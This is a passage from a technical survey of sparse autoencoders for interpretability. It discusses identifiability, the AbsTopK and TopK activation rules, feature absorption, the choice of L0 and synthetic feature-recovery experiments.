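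Nonnegativity doesn't always determine the components, even when images have only two pixels. The images (3, 1) and (1, 3) are nonnegative combinations of the components (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they could also be components themselves, and many pairs of components between these two pairs would work too. Donoho and Stodden show that this ambiguity arises whenever every pixel in every image is above some positive value. If the data also include (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one answer is left, because a component with any brightness in the second pixel cannot contribute to (1, 0). So (1, 0) has to be a component, and the same goes for (0, 1).

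Unlike NMF, an SAE requires only its latents to be nonnegative. Its decoder directions can have entries of either sign, so nothing limits how wide the cone they generate can be. Donoho and Stodden point out that any cone containing the data then fits inside a wider one that represents the data equally well. Nonnegative latents alone therefore can't determine a dictionary, and an SAE has to rely mostly on its sparsity prior to do so.

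For NMF, Donoho and Stodden prove that the factorisation is unique and correct under three conditions:

1. Each image is a sum of parts with nonnegative strengths, and each part appears in one of several positions.
2. Every part in every position has at least one pixel that no other part or position uses.
3. The data contain every combination of positions.

They tested the theorem on Swimmer, a set of 256 stick-figure images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each figure has a torso and four limbs, and each limb takes one of four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the theorem's conditions because it is in every image. Each figure shows a given limb in exactly one of its four positions, so NMF can reproduce every image perfectly either with the torso as a separate part or with a copy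 of it attached to all four versions of that limb.

Face photographs do not meet these conditions, since no collection contains every combination of eyes, noses and mouths. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why NMF found parts in the 1999 images, and that result did not hold for all faces.

### Whole faces from the same constraint

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated the experiment on the original images and again found parts. On a second collection, the ORL face database, NMF returned whole faces, as other researchers had reported. They attributed the difference mainly to the ORL faces being less carefully aligned. If an eye falls on different pixels in different photographs, no single local component can represent it.

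Hoyer then added a constraint on sparseness, which he defined for a vector v of length n as

(√n − Σ|vᵢ| / √Σvᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

This equals 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries have the same size. As Hoyer raised the sparseness of the ORL component images from 0.5 to 0.75, they changed from whole faces to parts. On the original images, NMF again returned parts when he set the sparseness of the component images to 0.8. When he instead set the sparseness of the strengths to 0.8, it returned whole faces similar to those from vector quantisation. Both runs used the same images and the same nonnegativity constraint.

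SAEs apply sparsity to the strengths, as did the version that produced whole faces. That choice can still be right for a language model. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor who assumes that each disease is rare but can cause many symptoms, so the strengths should be sparse but the components need not be. Features in superposition are supposed to be like the diseases, each absent from most text but spread over many neurons when present. Sparse strengths also improved the result on small patches of natural scenes. Plain NMF returned round blobs, but with the sparseness of the strengths set to 0.85, it returned edges and lines at various angles, which vision researchers widely regard as the right components for such images.

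Faces have no agreed list of parts, so people judged these results by eye. Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, used images whose components are known. Each image is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels in which each of 16 possible bars, eight horizontal and eight vertical, appears with probability 1/8. The images fail the second of Donoho and Stodden's conditions, because every pixel lies on one horizontal and one vertical bar. With 32 components and 100 training images, most versions of NMF did poorly, and many returned fragments of bars. The version that constrained the component images to be sparse found 15.7 of the 16 bars on average, and the version that constrained both the components and their strengths found all 16. Spratling also found conditions under which the sparseness constraints caused NMF to miss components.

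### Two latents for one axis

Hoyer filtered the patches of natural scenes to show contrast, which is positive where a spot is brighter than its surroundings and negative where it is darker. NMF accepts only nonnegative data, so he split each contrast value into two channels, one for each sign. An SAE with nonnegative latents must likewise split any quantity that can be positive or negative. If a language model represented grammatical gender along a single direction w, positive for masculine and negative for feminine, the SAE would need one latent with direction w and another with direction −w.

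Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this splits single concepts into fragments, and they derive the usual activation rules to show where the split comes from. They start with the problem of finding the strengths for a known dictionary:

minimise ½‖y − Wx − b‖² + λR(x),

where R is a penalty. A standard algorithm, the proximal gradient method, alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and allowing for the penalty. Starting from x = 0 with a step size of 1, it first computes u = Wᵀ(y − b). It then replaces u with the vector v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v). An SAE's encoder has the same form as the first of these operations, with learned weights in place of Wᵀ, and its activation rule corresponds to the second.

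The penalty determines the rule. Suppose R counts the active features and forbids negative values. Keeping a positive entry u adds λ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds u²/2, so the algorithm keeps u if it is larger than √(2λ). Negative entries become zero, so the rule is JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Similarly, an L1 penalty gives a ReLU shifted by λ, and a fixed limit on the number of active features gives TopK.

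In each case the ban on negative values is a separate term that the researcher can leave out. Zhu and colleagues leave it out of the TopK penalty, and the resulting rule, AbsTopK, keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For u = (3, −4, 1) and one active latent, TopK returns (3, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0, −4, 0).

The derivation shows that sparsity and nonnegativity are independent choices, but not whether the features of language models have two ends. AbsTopK also makes its own assumption, because it is equivalent to a TopK SAE of twice the width in which every latent has a mirror image with the opposite encoder weights, offset and direction. A TopK latent is off whenever its u is negative, however large its magnitude, whereas an AbsTopK latent is reliably off only when u is close to zero. AbsTopK suits a network in which the opposite of every meaningful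 direction is also meaningful.

### How AbsTopK performs

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using text from the Pile. Each SAE had 16 latents per dimension. The TopK and AbsTopK SAEs had about a tenth as many active latents as dimensions, or 230 for Gemma. AbsTopK reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately in most settings. Some advantage is expected, since AbsTopK has twice as many directions available at equal width.

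They also report six benchmark scores for each of eight layers. AbsTopK has the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, ties in one and loses to at least one rival in seven. Its most consistent advantage is in spurious correlation removal. This test starts with a classifier that has learned to identify professions from biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The experimenter then switches off selected latents to remove the influence of gender. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK achieved 35 per cent of the possible improvement and TopK 26 per cent. One of AbsTopK's losses, on layer 20 of the same model, was in a test of how well a few latents identify a known concept. It scored 0.81 and TopK scored 0.84.

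Another experiment used latents to steer the models towards safer answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On layer 18, steering raised Qwen's score from 17.0 to 78.2 with TopK and to 81.3 with AbsTopK. Steering with a direction computed from labelled examples raised it to 80.6. This direction is the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the concept. On the other three layers tested, it scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK.

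Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two rules independently and got mixed results. They used artificial data and activation vectors from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, for 768 dimensions.

| Test | Better score | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, reconstruction error | lower | 0.447 | 0.318 |
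| Pythia-160M, reconstruction error | lower | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2, reconstruction error | lower | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Pythia-160M, spurious correlation removal | higher | 0.381 | 0.330 |

In the artificial data, the strengths came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so every feature had two ends by construction. AbsTopK's assumption was true there, and its error was 29 per cent lower. On the two real models its error was higher, even with twice the directions. If most features in those models had two ends, at least part of the gain would probably have carried over. But Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their result differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, so the comparison does not establish whether most features in the real models have two ends.

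They also point out that the test for spurious correlations may favour TopK. The test removes a concept by setting a latent to zero. For a TopK latent, zero means that the concept is absent, but an AbsTopK latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman", with zero as the midpoint. On the other hand, AbsTopK dictionaries from separate training runs resembled each other more closely than TopK dictionaries did, on both real models.

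### One two-ended feature or two separate ones

The hypothesis that features are directions does not specify whether a feature's strength can be negative. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as allowing both positive and negative strengths, and cite the word-embedding arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". That example is also consistent with strengths that are never negative, because switching off a "male" feature and switching on a "female" one would have the same effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis as treating each concept as a ray, which starts at zero and extends one way.

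The argument for one-sided features is based on how networks process a direction. A ReLU neuron with input weights w computes ReLU(w·y + b), which is zero when w·y is below the threshold −b. To respond to both ends of an axis, the network needs a second neuron with opposite weights, and the two neurons can have unrelated effects. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, separate features ended up in opposite directions because the ReLU could remove the negative interference between them. This argument does not apply to the linear operations in a language model, such as the final step that turns an activation vector into scores for the next token, because they pass on negative values as well as positive ones.

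The activation vectors of a single layer often aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. Let two separate features have nonnegative strengths a and b and directions w and −w, so that y = (a − b)w. If the features are never active together, a and b can be recovered from a − b. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial pairs of features, created as separate but mutually exclusive. A nonnegative SAE learned one direction per feature. A signed SAE with half as many latents merged each pair into one direction, and the sign indicated which feature was active.

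A nonnegative SAE can also lose one of the two features. In an audit with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a latent whose direction matched one feature and was almost exactly opposite to another, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 in absolute value. The latent was active whenever the matching feature appeared and never for the opposite one. A test that ignores signs would count both features as recovered.

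Telling a two-ended feature from two separate ones requires evidence from outside the layer. In labelled text, finding both concepts on the same token would suggest separate features, because the ends of a real axis exclude each other, just as a temperature cannot be both above and below average. Never finding them together proves little, because a word usually can't be both French and German, and these are not opposites. A more direct test is to move the activation vector along the axis in small steps, from one end through zero to the other, and record the model's output. If the axis represents a single quantity, the same outputs should keep changing in the same direction throughout. If it combines separate features, one set of outputs should fade out as the vector approaches zero, and a different set should respond on the other side.

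Some pairs of latents in real models seem to represent a single quantity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. Most of those active on more than 30 per cent had a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and decoder direction. In Gemma's layer 25, the combined activity of one such pair correlated closely with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction from the activation vectors lowered that uncertainty.

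Other pairs had no fixed opposition. In one passage, the two latents of a pair in layer 12 corresponded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, they corresponded to healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each end and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in about 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71 per cent when they came from elsewhere. This pair doesn't fit well as either one concept with two ends or two concepts.

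The training objective can also produce a pair of latents from a quantity that is never negative. Dorrell explains dense pairs with a model in which all the data lie along a single line. Suppose a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the relative position of a word in its sentence. A single nonnegative latent can represent it exactly, with an average L1 penalty of 0.5. An SAE can also represent it exactly by using its decoder offset to move the zero point to 0.5, then assigning one latent to values above 0.5 and another to values below. This reduces the average penalty to 0.25. In general, the median is the zero point that minimizes the average penalty, so a nonnegative feature avoids this split only if it is absent at least half the time.

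This calculation is for the L1 penalty, but Sun and colleagues also found pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. When they removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma's activation vectors and retrained SAEs on the result, almost no new dense latents appeared. The line that a dense pair represents is therefore present in the activation vectors, but its division into two latents comes from the nonnegativity constraint. If latents could be negative, one latent centred on 0.5 would represent the evenly spread feature with the same L1 penalty of 0.25.

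## Known features: the same data given to different sparse autoencoders

In a language model, nobody can check an SAE's latents against the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activation vectors from features they had chosen, and gave the same vectors to four kinds of SAE. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions, which is 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as in their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Features were active independently of one another, 20 per vector on average, with strengths that varied moderately around 1.

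These data satisfy the assumptions behind an SAE, since every vector is an exact sum of a few directions with nonnegative strengths. Korznikov and colleagues also gave each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average number of active latents, or L0 (20). The four SAEs were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries at once, so its first latents must give a rough reconstruction by themselves.

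They scored each SAE on explained variance and recovery. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average vector. Recovery measures how many true features have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one decoder direction.

When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka almost none, although all three had an explained variance of around 0.67. In a second dataset, the frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. All four methods reached an explained variance of 0.71 on this dataset, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent.

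TopK's success is surprising because it uses exactly 20 latents on every input, which didn't match the data. The true number of active features mostly ranged from 11 to 29 and was exactly 20 on about one input in eleven. BatchTopK uses 20 latents on average, which did match the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit restricts the alternative solutions training can find. If so, TopK's assumption helped because it was strict, even though it was slightly wrong.

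TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Korznikov and colleagues, however, attribute TopK's advantage in their own test to the simple data, because TopK did not stand out in their comparisons with partly random SAEs on a real model.

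### Why reconstruction was easy

A dictionary with no relation to the true features can reconstruct these vectors almost as well. Take one activation vector and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The cosines between the vector and the directions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 20 largest average about 0.28. Now add up those 20 directions. Their components along the vector all point the same way and add up to 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. Their components at right angles to it mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.96 × √20 = 4.3. Scaled to the best length, the sum reproduces

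5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

of the vector's squared length. An SAE can do this with a very simple encoder, which takes the inner product of the vector with each decoder direction and keeps the 20 largest. The three unsuccessful SAEs reached about 0.67, so training had added little to what random directions provide.

By a similar estimate, the true dictionary with the same simple encoder would reach an explained variance of only about 0.7. Explained variance therefore hardly distinguishes an SAE that has found every direction from one that has found none. A perfect encoder with the true dictionary would score close to 1, but an SAE's single-layer encoder scores far below that here.

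Unequal frequencies add a further reason. The most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can lower its average error a good deal by finding those alone. A feature that occurs three times in a million inputs has almost no effect on the average. Nearly all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent.

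### Directions and strengths

Compressed sensing gives a rough idea of how hard this test was. With a known random dictionary, L1 minimization recovers most vectors with s active features out of n if there are at least about 2s ln(n/s) measurements. (Recovering all such vectors takes about 2e·s·ln(n/s).) For 20 active features out of 3,200, the first formula gives about 203 measurements. The data have 100, which would be enough for about 8 active features.

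So even someone who knew all 3,200 directions could not rely on L1 to work out which 20 were active. The true strengths are almost certainly still the sparsest exact solution, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent (a spark of 101), but a direct search would have to cover about 5 × 10⁵¹ sets of 20 features.

TopK nevertheless found nearly all the directions in the same data. This is possible because all inputs share one dictionary, so errors on individual inputs can average out over millions of inputs.

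An SAE can therefore have the right directions and still select the wrong features for a given input. Suppose that every active feature has strength 1 and that the encoder takes the inner product of the vector with each true direction. An active feature then scores about 1, give or take 0.44 for interference from the other active features, and an inactive one scores about 0, give or take 0.45. About 13 of the 3,180 inactive features score high enough to be in the top 20, so only about 7 of the 20 selected features would be active. Learned encoder weights could do only slightly better, because the interference is about equally strong in every direction. Korznikov and colleagues measured only the recovery of directions, so TopK's 99.9 per cent does not mean that its latents were active on the right inputs.

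The same rule suggests that features may be harder to recover from their data than from the language model the data were meant to resemble. For 160 active features out of 73,728, the rule requires about 1,960 measurements, and Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 has 2,304 dimensions, though nobody knows whether those feature counts are right for Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test could only be more difficult, because their features were independent and real ones are correlated. Correlation does make recovery harder, but their ratio of active features to dimensions makes their own test harder too.

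### The wrong number of active features

Researchers who train an SAE on a language model have to guess L0, the average number of latents active per input. They usually treat it as a trade-off, since fewer active latents are easier to interpret but more give better reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the choice also changes which features the SAE finds.

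A case with two perpendicular features of strength 1 shows how. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features occur on another 40 per cent, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If its latents match the two features, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when that feature is alone but misses one feature whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. Turning the first latent 32 degrees towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.15, because the SAE reconstructs feature 1 less accurately when it is alone but captures most of the pair when both occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there.

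They confirmed this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, where there is no superposition. On average, two features were active. With L0 at 2, the SAE found all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive amount of feature 0 when it tended to occur with the others, a negative amount when it tended to be absent, and none when there was no correlation. This happens because the lower L0 leaves too few active latents to represent every active feature separately, so one latent can partly make up for another feature. If feature 0 is more likely when feature 1 is active, adding some of feature 0 to the latent for feature 1 lowers the error on average, and if it is less likely, subtracting some does.

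Negative correlations are common in language because a text about one topic usually leaves out most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component of the Harry Potter feature direction. Steering a model with such a latent also pushes it away from Harry Potter, and the opposite of a feature direction may not represent anything in the model.

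A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary when it was also limited to 5 active latents. Comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore favor the incorrect dictionary.

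The result also depends on whether L0 starts above or below the correct value, which was 11 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment. When they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

For models whose true features are unknown, they propose using similarity between decoder directions as a warning sign, because mixed latents share components and so have more similar directions. In the toy data, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0, or near it when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that value also did best on a benchmark of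 more than 100 tasks that test whether a few latents can identify a known concept. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

The evidence for an L0 of 200 is weaker than the evidence from the toy data. In Gemma, the average cosine is nearly flat over a wide range above the jump, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using this measure mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong. There may also be no single right L0. At an L0 of 750, the latents of a Gemma SAE seemed to fall into two groups, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

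A correct L0 isn't enough to recover the features either. It was enough with 50 features in 100 dimensions, but with 3,200 features, three of Korznikov and colleagues' four SAEs failed despite having the correct L0.

### Composed features

An SAE with no limit on its number of active latents can also merge features that often occur together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used two pairs of features, which one can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape. A small network learned to store the four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on its activation vectors mostly found the four diagonals, each representing a combination such as "green circle".

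The L1 penalty explains this. If a colour and a shape are both active at strength 1, the penalty is 2 for the true features and √2, or 1.41, for the diagonal. If their strengths a and b differ, the penalty is a + b for the true features and √2 times the larger of a and b for an exact reconstruction from the two nearest diagonals. For independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these penalties average 1 and 0.94, so the diagonals' penalty is still slightly lower on average.

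In another version of the experiment, 75 per cent of inputs had a single feature, either a colour or a shape. More of the SAEs then found the true features, but many still did not. The penalty no longer explains these failures well. A single feature of strength a incurs a penalty of a with the true dictionary and √2·a with the diagonals. If strengths are evenly spread and reconstruction is exact, the true features have the lower average penalty once more than about 22 per cent of inputs have a single feature. At 75 per cent, the SAEs that returned diagonals had probably settled on a worse solution than the objective allowed, so changing the prior would not necessarily have helped.

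The experimenters also tried an extra penalty on similar decoder directions, but it did not help because the four diagonals are at the same angles to each other as the four true directions. For the same reason, the average cosine proposed by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not detect this error.

### Absorption

Some features occur only when a more general one does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE's latent for the general feature stays off when the specific feature is present, and the specific feature's latent supplies the general feature's direction instead. They call this feature absorption.

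Let f₁ be the direction of the general feature and f₂ that of the specific one, perpendicular and of length 1. Whenever both are present, the activation vector is f₁ + f₂. Now choose any number δ between 0 and 1 and set up the SAE as follows:

- Latent 1 has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁.
- Latent 2 has encoder weights f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

If only the general feature is present, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 is off, which is correct. If both are present, latent 1 has the value 1 − δ and latent 2 has the value 1. The reconstruction is

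(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

It is exact for every δ. At δ = 0 the latents match the features, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. This is the ambiguity Wx = (WQ)(Q⁻¹x) again, where Q adds δ times the first direction to the second. The new strengths are x₁ − δx₂ and x₂. They stay nonnegative only because the specific feature never occurs without the general one, so requiring nonnegative strengths does not rule out the change.

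Sparsity favours it, as in the earlier example of a feature that never occurs alone. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which falls as δ rises. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.2, the penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Part of this reduction occurs because the second decoder direction is longer, but some of it remains when every direction has length 1, as in the earlier example.

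Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE on four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general feature into the latent for the specific one, but still recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption was only partial if the general feature's strength varied or the specific feature sometimes occurred alone.

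The main example from a real model is a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One of its latents is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent responds to variants of "short", and its direction has a small component along the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect an initial S. Removing this second latent's contribution made the model much worse at giving the first letter of "short", but removing everything in that contribution except the S component had no significant effect. So the activation vector contained the information about the letter, and the model used it, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was off.

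Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but they doubt that tuning width or sparsity can remove it. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later arrived at. The best L0 also differed between letters, so it seems to depend on which features a researcher wants to find.

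### A wrong prior or a weak encoder

An SAE can fail because its prior favours the wrong answer or because its encoder and training do not find the answer that the prior favours. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gives two worked examples that help distinguish these causes. In both, three features share two dimensions, and the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each true direction and applies a ReLU.

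In one example, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. The true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), but the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). These values reproduce the activation vector exactly, and they are the sparsest nonnegative values that do. The error comes entirely from aliasing, and a better encoder could not correct it.

In the other example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so changing all three strengths by the same amount stays within the null space. The true strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The exact nonnegative solution with the smallest L1 total is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is 0.3 below the true strength for each feature. The prior causes that part of the error, and the encoder causes the rest, from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0), because interference suppresses feature 2.

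Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, made this separation experimentally. An SAE computes its strengths in one pass, with weights fitted to the training data. Classical sparse coding instead solves the L1 problem from scratch for each input, with an iterative algorithm such as FISTA. The difference in accuracy between the two is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder is trained once and the computation this takes is spread over all later inputs.

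They generated artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features and tested whether the methods could tell if feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. The tests used combinations of features that never occurred in training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, can then learn to detect feature 1 partly from the presence of feature 2, and it fails when feature 2 is missing.

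FISTA with the true dictionary was right about 97 per cent of the time on new combinations, at every size. In the main experiment, its strengths also correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or above, although the paper's conclusion gives 0.83 as the lower bound. So the sparsity prior was good enough for these data when the dictionary was right.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the dictionaries that SAEs had learned and replaced only the encoders with FISTA. This hardly improved recovery because the decoder directions were substantially wrong, and better estimates of a feature's strength are of little use when its direction is wrong. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck.

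Their comparison with classical dictionary learning supports this. That method alternates between solving for the strengths with FISTA and improving the dictionary, under the same kind of L1 prior. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions (the rule of thumb gives 46), the correlation between its estimated strengths and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training vectors. The SAEs did not reach this level even with more data. With up to 500 features, dictionary learning also beat the linear probe on new combinations, with 92 per cent correct against 83. But it worked well only on small problems. By 5,000 features it recovered them no better than the SAEs did, and at 10,000 its correlation was down to about 0.3.

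The exchange of encoders shows that the finished dictionary was bad, but a weak encoder could have made it bad during training. The decoder learned its directions from the feature strengths the encoder supplied. If most of the reported features are wrong on each input, as in the estimate of 7 correct out of 20, the decoder fits its directions to the wrong inputs. Replacing the encoder after training would not correct those directions.

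On real models the differences are small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how accurately classifiers sorted texts when given the raw activation vectors or the output of each method. On eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with classical dictionary learning, 95.6 with the raw vectors and 94.6 with a TopK SAE. On Pythia-70M the three averages were within 0.2 points of each other. These tests did not include new combinations of concepts, which had produced the largest differences on artificial data, because no public benchmark withholds combinations from training.

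### Two proposed remedies

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE of their simplified type can recover the features fully when they are so sparse that almost every input has at most one. For less sparse features, they propose to change the reconstruction error. Their reweighted SAE minimises

‖Γ(y − ŷ)‖²,

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each dimension of the activation vector. Dimensions that mix many features get smaller weights, so that interference in them has less influence on training. Cui and colleagues report that this makes latents more interpretable and more often specific to one concept.

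The weights can change which imperfect reconstruction the SAE selects, but they cannot remove aliases. In the example with two opposite features, the wrong answer (0.5, 0.2, 0) has zero error whatever the weights are. The method also needs an estimate of how many features each dimension mixes, and that number depends on the unknown dictionary.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that an SAE can reconstruct data perfectly without finding any true feature. They built the Linear Representation Bench, artificial data that exactly follows the hypothesis that features are directions. In one test with four features, an SAE reconstructed the data with almost no error, although none of its directions matched a true one.

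Their analysis treats the features as so sparse that they occur one at a time. The error is then zero if and only if

W_dec σ(W_enc w) = w

for every true direction w, where σ is the activation rule. This says only that each direction must come out of the SAE as it went in. The SAE may use several latents to achieve that. It can rebuild (1, 0), for instance, by adding 0.71 times each of the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). An L1 penalty would count against this solution, because it costs 1.41 instead of 1, but the analysis covers the reconstruction error alone.

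Tang and colleagues also describe points where training can get stuck. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and returns (½, ½) for either, and the other is never active. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error, although the correct dictionary would have none. This helps explain why practitioners find it useful to restart latents that are never active.

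Their remedy, feature anchoring, fixes some of the SAE's features to directions the researcher already knows. They report that this recovers features much better, both on artificial data and on activation vectors from real networks. In a language model, the known directions have to come from outside the SAE, for example from labelled text. Anchoring therefore replaces part of the general prior with specific claims about which features exist. If one of those claims is wrong, the SAE will still contain the feature, because the researcher fixed it in advance.

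## Assumptions about the shape and timing of concepts

An SAE has built-in assumptions about features even when nobody anchors any of them, because its activation rule limits which groups of activation vectors a latent can pick out. Two SAEs with the same average number of active latents can therefore have different priors. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions about where concepts lie in activation space that are built into several common rules. They use "concept" to mean whatever a latent is supposed to detect, which in their tests is a labelled group of inputs, such as all nouns or all pictures of churches.

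A comparison of rules means little unless the SAEs are about equally sparse. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that eight kinds of SAE, trained at their default settings on a network that plays Othello, had between 32.5 and 1,808 active latents per input. Hindupur and colleagues chose their penalties to keep sparsity comparable.

### Half-planes and wedges

Hindupur and colleagues describe the activation rule as a projection. It turns the encoder's scores, a = W_enc y + b_enc, into the nearest list z within some permitted set S:

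z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − a‖².

- For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers.
- For TopK, S contains the lists without negative numbers that have at most K nonzero entries.
- JumpReLU adds two projections together. One is a ReLU shifted by the threshold, and the other is a step from 0 to 1, which restores the amount that the shift removed.

The value of a ReLU latent depends only on its own score, so the latent is active wherever w·y + b is positive. In two dimensions, this region is everything on one side of a straight line. In higher dimensions, the boundary is a hyperplane. JumpReLU latents also have flat boundaries, so a latent of either kind can match a concept exactly only if a hyperplane separates that concept from all the others.

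TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest scores. If the encoder has no offset, multiplying the input by a positive number scales every score equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a latent that is active at one point is active along the whole ray from the origin through that point. The region where a latent is active therefore consists of wedges that meet at the origin. TopK thus assumes that concepts lie in different directions, whatever their distance from the origin. It also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

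One of their artificial datasets shows how the two assumptions differ. It has six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3. The outer clusters, at (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0), form a triangle that contains the inner cluster at (1, 0), so any half-plane that contains this inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

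Suppose a ReLU latent points at the inner cluster, in direction (1, 0). The cluster scores 1 and its two outer neighbours score 1.5, so any threshold that includes the cluster also includes them. Turning the latent by 30 degrees excludes one neighbour, but any direction that excludes both includes the third outer cluster.

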